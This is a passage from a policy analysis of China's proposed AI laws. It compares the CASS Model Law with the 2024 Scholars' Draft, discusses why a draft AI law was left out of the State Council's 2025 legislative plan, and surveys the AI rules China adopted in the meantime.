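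Version 3.0 also has a "safe harbour" for generative AI, a rule that protects providers from liability if they meet certain conditions. Zhou and colleagues presented it as a balance between innovation and accountability, especially where it is unclear who or what caused the harm. A year earlier, Cheng had asked for a safe harbour under which providers would remove infringing content after a complaint. Cheng argued that providers often have little control over what a model produces, yet lawmakers tend to hold them responsible.

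### Criticisms and the drafters' responses

Several contributors to the DigiChina forum thought the draft's success would depend on what went on the negative list. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology, since companies would not know whether they needed a permit. Jason Zhou added that the draft did not explain how the list would relate to the science ministry's existing ethics reviews.

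Wang Jun, one of the drafters, had argued that consumers' distrust was holding the AI industry back and that clear duties would improve the business environment. This is a reasonable general case for regulation, but it does not help a company that cannot tell which duties apply. The new filing threshold in version 2.0 reduced costs for small providers outside the list but did not settle what belonged on it. Zhou Hui's objection to unclear risk levels applies equally to an unwritten list.

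The proposed AI office also drew doubts. The drafters wanted to avoid what Chinese commentators call "nine dragons governing the water" (九龙治水), where many agencies claim authority over the same subject. Shi pointed out that data protection still had this problem, even though the law gives the Cyberspace Administration of China a coordinating role. A new office would need powers to investigate and enforce, and lawmakers would have to limit the powers of existing agencies. Chen added that other regulators already handled competition, privacy and the individual industries that use AI, so the drafters had to identify which harms existing law could not address.

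In version 2.0, the drafters kept the office, set out its duties more systematically, and had it appoint a committee of ethics experts to study ethical problems and guide reviews. Zhou Hui defended a single authority as a way to avoid duplicate supervision, but did not explain which powers other agencies would give up. A group of scholars probably cannot settle that question. Cheng suggested a more cautious approach, in which the law would leave room for later changes to how agencies coordinate.

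Dorwart worried that the draft overlapped with data protection law. Companies would have to match its categories of developer and provider to the different roles in the Personal Information Protection Law, and might face several similar filings and security assessments. Cheng later reported that companies were already struggling to separate evaluations of large models from ethics reviews. Version 3.0 proposed that officials assess whether new and existing rules suit AI's changing technology and risks. These assessments could reveal duplicate requirements but would not by themselves remove them.

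The drafters responded most directly to criticism about open source. Chen had criticised version 1.0 for treating open-source models like any others, even though their developers may be researchers who cannot afford continuing compliance work. Chen also valued these models as competition for dominant companies that keep their best models private. In version 2.0, people who offered free, open-source AI could have their liability reduced or removed under certain conditions. The drafters also proposed special compliance guidance and encouraged government agencies to buy open-source products that met national standards. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules*, which probably refers to version 3.0, reported a further recommendation to clarify when developers of open-source foundation models may train on copyrighted works.

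The Model Law added support for small companies more slowly. Cheng argued in 2024 that applying the same rules to all companies would favour large ones, because small ones had less computing power, data and staff, and often knew little about the existing requirements. Cheng proposed simpler filing and cheaper testing for small companies. The user threshold in version 2.0 already exempted many small providers from filing. Version 3.0 added tax incentives and a system of third-party evaluation to support small and medium-sized companies.

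## What did the second academic draft propose, and how do the two differ?

Seven months after version 1.0 of the CASS Model Law, a different group of scholars presented its own complete draft AI law in Beijing. This Scholars' Draft, dated 16 March 2024, has 96 articles, 23 more than the Model Law. It is available in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

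CSET introduced the text as a "preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", which makes it sound more official than it is. The Chinese title includes the label 学者建议稿 ("scholars' proposed draft"), and the draft has no more legal standing than the Model Law.

### Who wrote it, and why

Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, led the work with scholars from five other universities, in Beijing, Xi'an, Shanghai, Chongqing and Wuhan. The seventh institution is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, though Akin Gump credited seven law schools. Zhang was also a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*.

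In the 2024 symposium by Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, Cheng Ying, the institute's drafter, called for a safe harbour and lighter duties for small companies. Cheng was therefore arguing partly for provisions of the Scholars' Draft and was not a neutral critic of the Model Law.

Global Times reported from the launch that all the drafters had previously taken part in legislative work, and that scholars usually offer two or three drafts before China passes an important law.

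Article 1 of the Model Law begins with regulating AI, while Article 1 of the Scholars' Draft begins with promoting innovation. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), a journal article on what kind of AI law China needs, Zhang Linghan argued that the law should aim to promote development and should consist of general provisions that lawmakers would improve step by step.

In the symposium she also used Premier Li Qiang's line that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. Wang Hongyu of the NPCSC's working body made the same point in his July 2024 speech, so her starting point was close to that of at least some officials.

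### Critical AI

The main control in the Scholars' Draft is a category called "critical AI" (关键人工智能). Article 50 lists four types:

1. AI in critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and payment systems.
2. AI with a significant effect on people's lives, freedom, dignity or similar personal rights.
3. Foundation models that reach a certain level of computing power, parameters (the internal values a model learns in training) and scale of use.
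4. Other cases that laws or administrative regulations specify.

Cheng told Global Times that this was narrower than the European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament had adopted three days before the launch and which covers eight high-risk areas. But the second type is not obviously narrow, since it could include medical software, police facial recognition and perhaps hiring tools. The third gives no numbers for size, so a company could not tell from the law whether its model was large enough to be covered.

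Regulators would identify critical AI and announce the results (Article 62). A provider would have seven working days after receiving its notice to register on a national platform, and the authority would have 30 working days to complete the filing or ask for more material (Article 53). The provider would not need a permit, and the draft does not require it to withdraw the product while the filing is pending.

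Developers and providers of critical AI would have to:

- plan and build security measures together with the system itself;
- set up a security department and publish the contact details of the person in charge;
- assess risks at least once a year, fix the problems and report to the authority;
- tell users about security risks and give them a practical way to supervise the system;
- prepare an emergency plan and report incidents;
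- report mergers, splits and closures.

These duties closely follow China's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure, which protect important networks from attack and failure. As a result, they focus on organisation and security and include little on whether a system gives correct answers.

Providers of ordinary AI would have duties too. They would need to assess risks, including bias, before release and again after significant changes (Article 42). They would also have to report major incidents and label content that could mislead the public. They would still need any permit that another law or administrative regulation requires (Article 49).

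The lack of a new permit may matter less than it seems. McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024), in *Regulating AI in China*, report that regulators already treat the filing of generative AI models more like licensing, because they withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model's safety. Regulators could do the same with critical AI. But a filing that starts after release would still let a company develop and launch its product first.

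### Large models and open source

Article 90 puts most of the legal responsibility for foundation models on whoever builds products on them. A model's provider would share liability only if it knew, or should have known, about illegal activity and failed to act. The model's developer would also have to sign a contract with those who build on it, setting out permitted uses, risk handling and liability.

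Article 77 adds duties for "general-purpose AI", which the draft defines as AI with broad cognitive abilities that can be applied in multiple fields. CSET's translator notes that the Chinese term can also mean "artificial general intelligence", but an ordinary chatbot could fit this definition. Developers would have to use "value alignment", meaning methods that make a system act in line with human values, run regular safety assessments based on the system's risks and capabilities, and report the results.

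Version 1.0 of the Model Law has no comparable test of capabilities. Still, the Scholars' Draft sets no standard that a system must meet and does not specify what a regulator should do after a bad result.

The Scholars' Draft is much more favorable to open-source developers. Article 95 excludes free, open-source AI from the law, along with scientific research and personal or family use. It leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission. Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, argued in the symposium that open-source developers cannot effectively control what others do with their models, and that extra duties would damage the open-source ecosystem. Han also feared that, without the research exemption, university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality rules for pure research.

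The exclusion has no size limit. A company could publish a very large model for free and avoid all the critical-AI duties, even if the model was as capable as a paid one that regulators had designated. Article 95 also fits poorly with Article 90, which exempts open-source foundation models from shared liability. They would not need that exemption if the law did not apply to them.

### Training data

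The Scholars' Draft is most generous to developers on copyright. Under Article 24, a developer could train a model on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use served a different purpose or function from the original, did not affect the material's normal use, and did not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The developer would also have to mark the source conspicuously.

McLellan and colleagues knew of no reported Chinese case on whether developers may train on unlicensed works, so the article would have addressed an open question. CSET writes in its introduction that the draft allows such training "in most cases", but that would depend on how courts read the three conditions. A news publisher, for example, could argue that a chatbot trained on its articles takes away its readers. The duty to mark sources would also be hard to apply to a model trained on billions of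 web pages, and the draft does not specify where the mark should appear.

The draft has no similar exception for personal data. Article 34 prohibits developers and providers from collecting non-essential personal information, and from using AI to analyse someone's habits, interests, finances or health without consent or another legal basis. The CASS team was more favourable to developers on this point. When he presented version 2.0 of the Model Law, Zhou Hui suggested reducing data protection duties during the development of foundation models.

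### Rights of users, workers and others

The Scholars' Draft has a separate chapter on rights. If an AI product may significantly affect someone's interests, that person could demand an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone and ask for a new one with human involvement (Article 35). Version 1.0 of the Model Law gives only users a right to an explanation. The difference matters to job applicants and patients, who are often not the ones using the software.

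Employers could not punish or dismiss workers solely on the basis of AI (Article 37). AI providers that refused a request to exercise these rights would have to explain why, and the person who made the request could sue (Article 40).

Article 36 covers ownership of AI output. Users could receive copyright or patent protection, depending on how much they contributed, but would have to disclose that AI had generated most of the result. This resembles a 2023 judgment, described by McLellan and colleagues, in which the Beijing Internet Court protected an AI-generated picture because its creator had written long prompts and adjusted the image several times.

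### Particular uses, and who supervises them

Chapter 6 has rules for nine uses: government decisions, courts, news, medicine, social media bots, biometric recognition, self-driving cars, social credit and general-purpose AI. In government, courts and medicine, people may treat an AI decision only as a reference. Article 74 gives priority to other techniques over biometric recognition if they can do the same job.

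Zheng Zhifeng, another drafter, explained in the symposium that these articles cover typical problems in general terms and guide later laws on each field. Cheng recommended leaving road-testing rules and liability for medical AI to those later laws. The medical article is accordingly one sentence long and does not mention liability.

Under the draft, each State Council department would supervise AI in its own field, and a national mechanism would coordinate them (Articles 58 and 59). The draft creates no new regulator. It calls all of these departments "main oversight departments for AI", so where it requires a company to report to "the" department, it is not always clear which one is meant.

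### Liability and insurance

When an ordinary AI product causes harm, its provider must pay if it breached a duty under the law (Article 85). A provider of critical AI must pay unless it can prove it was not at fault. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes this reversed burden of proof as applying to developers, but Article 85 places it only on providers.

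Article 87 gives a provider a safe harbour when a user infringes someone's rights with its AI service. After a complaint, the provider must forward the notice to the user and take measures such as blocking prompts or closing the account. If it is too slow, it shares liability for the additional damage. It also shares liability if it knew or should have known about the infringement and did nothing.

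Unusually, the draft would let insurers supervise AI companies' safety. An insurer could inspect a company's safety if the contract allowed it, recommend improvements, and raise the premium or cancel the policy if the company failed to maintain safety (Article 44). Injured people could claim directly from the insurer and seek any remaining compensation from whoever caused the harm (Article 91). Because insurance would be voluntary, insurers would supervise only the companies that bought it.

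### The two drafts side by side

| | CASS Model Law (version 1.0 unless stated) | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for stricter control | The product is on a negative list that the regulator writes | Regulators identify the product as critical AI under four headings in the law |
| Permit | Yes, before development starts | No new permit; critical AI needs a filing after identification |
| Regulator | A new National AI Office | Existing departments, with a coordination mechanism |
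| Copyrighted training data | No specific rule; version 2.0 proposed some use without permission | Free use without permission under three conditions, with the source marked |
| Personal data in training | No specific exception; Zhou Hui proposed lighter duties with version 2.0 | No specific exception |
| Liability | A developer or provider that breached its duties pays unless it proves it was not at fault | Critical AI: the provider pays unless it proves it was not at fault. Other AI: the provider pays if it breached its duties |
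| Open source | No exemption; version 2.0 added conditional relief from liability | Outside the law if free |
| Maximum general fine for a company | RMB 50 million or 4% of the previous year's revenue | RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's revenue |

Wang and colleagues contrast a centralised, precautionary Model Law with a more flexible Scholars' Draft that favours innovation. Two of them, Lingfeng Zhu and Yue Zhu, also co-wrote version 3.0 of the Model Law, though their comparison is not noticeably hostile to the Scholars' Draft. The contrast holds for permits, regulators and open source, but not for penalties. The Scholars' Draft has the higher maximum fine and would also let regulators temporarily ban responsible managers from senior posts.

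The drafts also treat foreign companies differently. The second has no equivalent of the Model Law's local-entity and citizenship conditions for permits. Xu Xiaoben, one of its drafters, told Global Times that the draft added no obligations for foreign companies beyond existing investment rules.

### An example: a hospital's diagnostic tool

Suppose a company develops an AI tool that looks for tumours in chest scans and sells it to a hospital. The tool misses a tumour, the doctor trusts the result, and the patient is treated too late.

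Under version 1.0 of the Model Law, the company's earlier duties depend on the negative list. If the tool is on the list, the company needed a permit before starting development and had to make sure humans could intervene at any time. If not, the company had to file the tool within 10 working days of launch. Either way, it had to test the tool for security before release and audit it at least every two years. The hospital is a user, and the Model Law gives users almost no duties.

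Under the Scholars' Draft, the company had to assess the tool's risks before release, take steps to improve its training data and tell the hospital about the tool's limits. Because the tool affects patients' lives, it also fits the second type of critical AI. As Wang and colleagues read the draft, however, the extra duties begin only after the tool is designated as critical AI. The hospital also had a duty, because Article 72 allows AI decisions in medicine only as a reference. The doctor should have examined the scan independently.

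The answer to who pays also differs:

- **The company, under the Model Law.** It pays if it breached a duty under the law and cannot prove that it was not at fault. The negative list makes no difference here.
- **The company, under the Scholars' Draft.** If regulators had designated the tool as critical, the company pays unless it proves that it was not at fault, and the patient does not have to identify a breached duty. If they had not, the company pays only if it breached one.
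- **The hospital.** The Scholars' Draft makes a user pay if it was at fault, and the doctor's reliance on the tool would be strong evidence of that. The Model Law has no such rule, but China's Civil Code already makes hospitals liable for harm to patients through their own or their staff's fault.

Under the Scholars' Draft, the company and the hospital may both have to pay, but the draft gives no formula for dividing the amount between them. If either has insurance that covers the tool, the patient can claim from the insurer first.

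The patient may have another option under either draft. If the tool counts as a medical device and is defective, the Civil Code lets the patient claim from the manufacturer or the hospital without proving fault. A hospital that pays can then recover the money from the manufacturer. Proving a defect is difficult, since even a good diagnostic tool misses some tumours.

This patient could therefore be better protected under the Scholars' Draft, despite its lighter controls before release, but only if regulators had designated the tool in time. The result could change if the hospital had downloaded a free, open-source model and run it itself. Read literally, Article 95 would put the model outside the law, so even the rule that doctors may use it only as a reference might not apply. Han's explanation suggests a narrower reading, in which the exclusion protects whoever gave the model away but not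 the hospital that used it.

### Criticisms and the drafters' answers

Zhou Hui's objection to unclear risk levels also applies to the Scholars' Draft. Under Article 61, regulators would sort AI into grades and categories and keep adjusting the standards. In the same symposium, Zhang Linghan defended this flexibility as a way to avoid treating all AI alike and to keep up with the technology. That explains why the categories should change, but a company would still have to wait for regulators to tell it where its product belongs.

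Supervision by many departments is open to the "nine dragons" criticism that the CASS team used to justify a single office. Cheng wanted to leave coordination open to later change, and noted that a general-purpose model affects too many fields for any one existing regulator to cover. Leaving the question open is realistic, because Chinese ministries would probably resist losing powers, but it postpones solving the coordination problem.

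Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, raised a broader concern about safety. She warned that China's lenient approach to AI regulation could let rules fall behind the technology and lead to accidents or even disasters. She was writing about Chinese policy in general, but her concern fits a draft that lets a company release a powerful model before any regulator has examined it. Cheng argued that China was still catching up in AI and that uniform regulation could slow it further. Zhang Linghan answered that the stricter duties for critical AI would protect safety while reducing the burden on everyone else. This answer is weakest for open-source models, which the draft exempts no matter how powerful they are.

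In the symposium, Yang Jianjun, one of the drafters, called for the law to prohibit certain evaluations of people based on their faces or fingerprints, and to prevent social scoring and the detection of emotions at work or in education. The Scholars' Draft does not contain these limits. It allows AI in social credit scoring as long as it does not infringe people's rights, such as equal access to public services.

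Some outside readers saw the draft as giving power to the state. The Capitol Forum's *Chinese Academics Recommend AI Act Should Give Government Power* (2024) emphasised that officials could remove questionable uses of AI and revoke companies' licences. Article 82 allows regulators to suspend a business or have its licence revoked, but only for serious violations, and the Model Law contains similar powers.

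### Where the drafts agree

Each team proposed a single national law covering the development, provision and use of AI, including activity abroad that may affect China's interests. Zheng observed that both organised their support for industry around algorithms, computing power and data. Both drafts also provide for supervised trials with reduced liability, labels for some AI-generated content, lawsuits on behalf of large groups, and lighter penalties for companies with effective compliance systems. Neither has a list of banned AI uses like the one in the EU's AI Act.

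The drafts also use similar tests to decide which AI needs closer control, based on its importance to the economy and society and the harm it could do. In the Model Law, the harm must follow an attack or misuse. The Scholars' Draft drops that condition, so its test also covers systems that cause harm through their own mistakes.

*AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists two more similarities: special requirements for AI above a certain size, and exemptions for open source. Both need qualification, because version 1.0 of the Model Law applies its special duties to every foundation model, whatever its size, and the CASS team added its more limited relief for open source only in version 2.0.

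Later versions of the Model Law also moved closer to the Scholars' Draft on copyright and safe harbours. The main exception is licensing, which version 3.0 kept for high-risk uses, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*.

Both drafts leave the list of products that would face the strictest rules to regulators, who would write it after the legislature passed the law.

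## Why was the draft AI law missing from the 2025 plan?

The government's draft AI law was no longer among the 16 bills for submission or the 25 preparatory bills in the State Council's 2025 plan. The plan came out on 14 May, as Xinhua's *China's State Council outlines legislative priorities for 2025* (2025) reported, about six weeks after the CASS team presented version 3.0 of its Model Law.

The State Council kept AI legislation in the text of the 2025 plan but did not name a bill. A paragraph on science, education and culture lists items on copyright, computer chip layouts and historic towns, then ends with the sentence 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作 ("advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI"). The attached list of projects and drafters does not mention AI. On the five-level scale for the annual plans, AI legislation fell from level 2, a preparatory bill, to level 1, a mention in the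 text. Only one other subject has a similar entry, a promise to "advance legislation on outbound investment" (推进对外投资立法).

The full plan could conceivably have listed the draft AI law, because the government noted that it had shortened the published text. But it had little reason to hide the title of a bill it had already announced twice. Neither the State Council nor the Ministry of Justice is known to have explained the change.

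The legislature's position hardly changed. NPCSC leaders approved their 2025 plan in principle in December 2024 and revised it on 18 April 2025. The NPCSC again put the healthy development of AI at the end of its preparatory list, now alongside the fiscal and tax system and the control of illegal conduct online. It again asked "the relevant parties" to press ahead with research and drafting. The 2024 entry had begun with the verb "research" (研究), which the NPCSC dropped in 2025. That may have strengthened the entry slightly, but it still gave no title for a law. In March 2025, the NPCSC's annual work report had promised only more research on AI legislation, according to *Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields* (Cao, 2025).

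Observers interpreted the State Council's change in different ways. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) said that the law had not advanced in priority. That is true but understates the change, since the law had moved down a level. A guide for lawyers from the legal publisher Chambers described a shift from a standalone law to promoting AI's healthy development within the existing legal system. This fits the State Council's wording better, but it makes the change sound final, and the State Council returned to the idea of a comprehensive law a year later.

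### Xi Jinping's call for faster lawmaking

The Politburo, a body of the Party's most senior leaders, held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025, nine days before the date on the State Council's circular. At these sessions, an outside expert lectures on a single policy issue and Xi Jinping then gives a speech. The Politburo's only earlier session on AI was in October 2018.

CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) is an English version of the official summary. Xi called for officials to speed up work on "the relevant laws and regulations", along with policies, rules for applications and ethical standards. He described the risks of AI as unprecedented and asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

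Xi had not asked for a single AI law in that speech, so the plan's omission of one is less odd than it seems. He asked for "laws and regulations", the same broad phrase that the State Council used for its 2017 targets, and officials could satisfy that request with amendments and regulations. Most of the speech concerned chips, software, data, industry and education. The Party's Central Committee also agreed to the State Council's plan, so the leadership presumably saw no contradiction. Nine days would in any case have left little time to rewrite a plan that many ministries had contributed to.

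Specialists in a DigiChina forum disagreed about what the speech meant for regulation. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expected regulators to act soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that Chinese leaders had never before called AI risks unprecedented, and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a summary. But they doubted the speech would speed up regulation much, because the bodies that write AI standards already had detailed work plans. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed since 2018, with no mention of large language models or AI agents.

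The cautious readings proved right about a general AI law within three weeks. Singer's prediction was more accurate for narrower legislation, since the NPCSC added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law six months after the speech.

### What the science ministry had drafted

The best evidence of how far the AI bill had progressed comes from the NPC's replies to its own delegates. Groups of delegates can submit bills at the yearly session, usually to ask for a new law. The Congress has not acted directly on such a bill in decades, according to the *January 2024* issue of NPC Observer's newsletter (Changhao, 2024). Instead, it refers the bills to its special committees, which consult the ministries and report back at the end of the year. The committees' replies sometimes disclose work that the ministries have not announced.

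| Year | What delegates wanted from an AI law | What the committee reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Protection of basic rights, ethical rules, a system of supervision and review, and international cooperation | Ministries had begun preliminary research, including discussions on privacy and liability |
| 2024 | Stronger protection of state secrets and measures against AI-aided espionage | The Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting and had a "framework draft" |
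| 2025 | Support for innovation, including state funding and favourable financial policies | No meaningful update |

Thirty delegates, led by Fang Lan of Shaanxi province, submitted the 2023 bill. The NPC's education, science, culture and public health committee grouped it with nine other projects that needed more research and drafting. In its report, which the NPC Standing Committee (NPCSC) approved that December, the committee hoped to get those nine into either the five-year plan or an annual plan "when conditions are ripe". For the AI law it mentioned only an annual plan, presumably because the five-year plan already covered AI. The NPCSC lacked a concrete bill it could schedule.

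In its reply, the committee also cited the AI regulations that Shanghai and Shenzhen passed in 2022 and the national rules on generative AI from July 2023. It presented them as China's first steps in AI legislation, so it already saw local and narrow rules as part of the same effort.

The official plans had left open who was drafting the law and whether any text existed. Changhao (2025) reported in February 2025 that, according to the 2024 reply, the science ministry was in charge and had a framework draft. The term suggests an outline of the law's structure and main provisions, well short of a text ready for the Ministry of Justice. In the same set of reports, by contrast, the environment ministry said it had completed a draft climate law. The committee promised to urge faster work on the AI law.

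A few months before the bill disappeared from the State Council's plan, a ministry was working on it and an NPC committee wanted it sooner. So the government probably had not abandoned the project by the end of 2024, though it could have changed course in early 2025.

The 2025 proposal caused some confusion abroad. Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025) recorded a motion that the NPCSC had announced on 17 June and marked it "under deliberation". *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*, from the auditing firm BABL AI, attributed the proposal to the Congress in its headline, although the article made clear that it came from delegates. Neither entry shows that the NPCSC had received a bill from the government. According to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates'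 2025 Legislative Proposals*, the committees had nothing significant to add on the AI law by the end of the year.

Regulators gave a more revealing answer when delegates asked for a law to promote another new field, the "low-altitude economy", meaning drones and other aircraft that fly below 1,000 metres. The regulators agreed in principle, but replied that the industry was still moving from trial uses to regulated development and that no country had mature experience to draw on. They preferred to regulate urgent matters first, partly through lower-level rules, and the committee agreed.

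Some delegates also wanted a narrower AI law. In March 2025 Lei Jun, the founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, proposed a law covering only the use of AI to imitate people's faces and voices. Science and Technology Daily (2025) reported that Lei wanted clear limits on such uses, better rules of evidence for victims and heavier criminal penalties.

### Which explanations have evidence behind them

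Officials have publicly discussed several possible reasons for delaying a general law, but no official is known to have linked those reasons to the 2025 plan. Any explanation of why the bill no longer appeared in the plan is therefore partly inference.

The best-documented reason is a preference for other legal tools. In a July 2024 speech, Wang Hongyu gave priority to interpreting existing law and making narrow rules. Wang also suggested adjusting the criminal law to address serious crimes involving AI. A government following this approach would have little need to keep a general AI law in its yearly plan.

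Geopolitechs noted that Wang would have needed the working body's approval to speak, so the speech was more than a personal opinion. The speech still came from the legislature, and the State Council decides what goes into its own plan. But its 2025 plan contains a similar principle. When conditions are not yet right for a law and officials need experience from trials, the government should first seek or issue decisions authorising those trials. The principle applies to all subjects, and the plan does not connect it to AI.

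Competition with the United States is also a documented concern. Wang warned that China could lose its competitive position if it emphasised safety too much. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society interpreted Xi's demand for home-grown chips and software as a response to American technology controls. But competition could equally be a reason to pass a law. The 2025 delegates wanted one to help fund the industry, and both academic drafts have chapters on promoting AI. Competition therefore explains caution about strict duties better than it explains the absence of a bill.

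The EU's AI Act may also have persuaded the State Council to remove the bill, but this is only an inference. Wang's warning against copying other countries shows a reluctance to follow the Act. However, Chinese lawmakers could write a much lighter law, as the Scholars' Draft shows.

Official statements lend some support to the explanation that the technology was changing too fast. Wang called for a phased and prudent approach, and regulators cited immature technology as a reason to delay the low-altitude law. They probably think the same way about AI, but in their published replies on the AI law, the committees mention only "conditions", without specifying which were missing.

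Disagreement over who should regulate AI is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. *人工智能立法* (2024), a comparison with EU law by Xu Wei and Zhang Limei, lists an unclear regulator among five problems in China's existing AI rules. The science ministry was drafting the law, but the Cyberspace Administration had led seven agencies in issuing the generative AI rules, so the ministry would have had to define the powers of bodies it did not control. Drafting such a law can involve many agencies. For the Digital Economy Promotion Law, an NPC committee formed a drafting team with 18 other agencies. However, no public document shows a dispute between ministries over the AI law.

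The State Council may also have omitted the draft AI law partly to tidy up its plan. The plan listed 34 preparatory bills in 2023 and 25 in 2025, partly because some had moved on to the legislature. The Pharmacists Law was also missing in 2025, even though the health ministry had circulated drafts in 2017, 2020 and 2021. The State Council must coordinate its plan with the NPCSC's, and in 2025 it adopted the phrase that the NPCSC had used since 2023.

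The science ministry's draft was most likely left out of the 2025 plan because it was still at an early stage and officials preferred to deal with urgent problems through narrower rules. By replacing the bill's title with "legislative work", the State Council could let the drafting continue without promising a single law. Disputes between ministries may have mattered just as much, but that is hard to establish from public sources.

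After the plan came out, officials continued to treat law as one tool among several. At a conference in November 2025, senior officials called for legal "red lines", ethics guidelines and technical standards, according to China Daily (2025). Vice-minister of justice Li Mingzheng told the conference that China must advance development and security together, a position that supporters and opponents of an early AI law can both accept.

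### The case for a law now and the case for waiting

Most scholars supported legislation by the time of the 2024 symposium by Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, but those who urged patience held views closer to those of officials. Some of the writing below dates from 2026, too late to have influenced the 2025 plan, but it explains each side's reasoning more fully than officials have.

Wang Yi, a law scholar at CASS, argued for a dedicated AI law in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026). Wang Yi argued that China's AI rules are scattered across many fields and have no common purpose, so they leave some activities unregulated and subject others to duplicate supervision. Wang Hongyu prefers interpreting existing laws, which answers the complaint about unregulated activities, since courts and lawmakers can close many gaps that way.

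Interpreting existing rules is much less useful for reducing duplication. A court can decide what a copyright rule means for AI, but it cannot reorganise the duties of several ministries that all supervise the same product. The State Council could reorganise some of those duties through an administrative regulation, so even duplication does not strictly require a law.

Yao Xu of Fudan University argued for small, quick legislative steps in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). Yao thinks the wider effects of a new technology may become visible only after about ten years. A comprehensive law written before then could regulate the wrong things, and laws take longer to correct than ministry rules.

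Supporters of an early law do not claim to know how AI will develop. Zhang Linghan proposed beginning with general provisions and improving them step by step. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei proposed a general law with separate rules for particular fields, and controls that regulators would adjust to each use. Both sides therefore accept gradual lawmaking but disagree about whether a general law should come first or last. If it comes first, its provisions may be so general that they change little until regulators fill in the details.

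**Would a law hold back innovation?** Critics of the EU's AI Act say its strict risk levels make it harder for small companies to enter the market. Wang Yi acknowledged this criticism but added that the lighter American approach has drawn complaints about data misuse and algorithmic discrimination. Wang Yi rejected the idea that lawmakers must choose between safety and innovation, arguing that a law that sets clear duties and gives people remedies would build trust in the technology and make people more willing to use it.

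Xu Wei and Zhang Limei responded differently to the fear of overregulation. They wanted the law to set a clear minimum of safety so that officials could not keep expanding what counts as security at the industry's expense. Such a law would restrain regulators as well as companies. Wang Hongyu shared their concern about excessive caution but reached nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. Both arguments for a law depend on precise drafting, which neither academic draft fully achieved.

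*中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, objected to early, strict and comprehensive regulation driven by anxiety about risk. It argued that such regulation treats AI as one uniform thing and overlooks differences in its stage of development, abilities and uses. The essay called instead for a law that matches controls to what a system can do and the task it performs.

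Lei Jun's proposal for a law on imitated faces and voices avoids the problem by regulating one harm at a time. This works well when the harm is easy to identify and comes from a particular use, but less well for a general-purpose model that one company offers to schools, hospitals, banks and software developers. A flaw in that model could cause different harms in every field, and each regulator might see only the harms in its own field. This is a better argument for a general law than the number of existing rules, and it became stronger as more Chinese companies built their products on a few large models.

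## Which AI rules did China adopt while the law waited?

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must follow at least four sets of AI rules, as well as general laws on data, privacy and civil liability. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued most of the AI rules jointly with other ministries. The NPCSC has added one article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law.

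Some of the documents below are "normative documents", which ministries issue by notice. They rank below ministry rules and cannot create penalties of their own.

| Subject | In force | Issuer | Rank | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Cyberspace Administration and three others | Ministry rule | File influential algorithms; let users switch off personalised recommendations |
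| Deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | Cyberspace Administration and the industry and public security ministries | Ministry rule | Verify users' identities; label synthetic content |
| Generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration and six others | Ministry rule | Pass a security assessment and file; use lawful training data |
| Labelling | 1 September 2025 | Cyberspace Administration and three others | Normative document | Add visible and hidden labels |
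| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | 1 January 2026 | NPCSC | Law | None placed directly on companies |
| Ethics review | Spring 2026 | Ten departments | Normative document | Set up an ethics committee; get expert review of some high-risk work |
| Companion AI | 15 July 2026 | Cyberspace Administration and four others | Ministry rule | Prevent emotional dependence; step in when a user is in danger |
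| Devices with AI agents | Issued 6 November 2026 | Industry ministry | Normative document | Assess risks; plan software updates |

### From recommendation algorithms to chatbots

The 2022 rules require a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation" (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力). Later AI rules use the same test, which in practice covers most chatbots open to the public.

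The same rules bar companies from using a customer's preferences or habits to set unreasonably different prices, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview by the law firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026).

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for techniques that generate or alter text, images, sound or video, including deepfakes. Xie and colleagues explain that the filing duty in the deep synthesis rules also covers companies that only supply the technology to others.

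The generative AI measures apply to any service that generates content for the public in China, but exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. The April 2023 draft contained fines, but regulators dropped them from the final text, as PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) points out. Where no other law or regulation sets a penalty, regulators start with milder steps and can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct the problem or the breach is serious.

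The labelling rules made an existing duty more specific. Chatbots, AI writing tools, synthetic voices and face swaps need visible labels, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Other content can carry a hidden label, such as a watermark. Internet platforms must warn users when they detect or suspect AI-generated content.

### One article in a law

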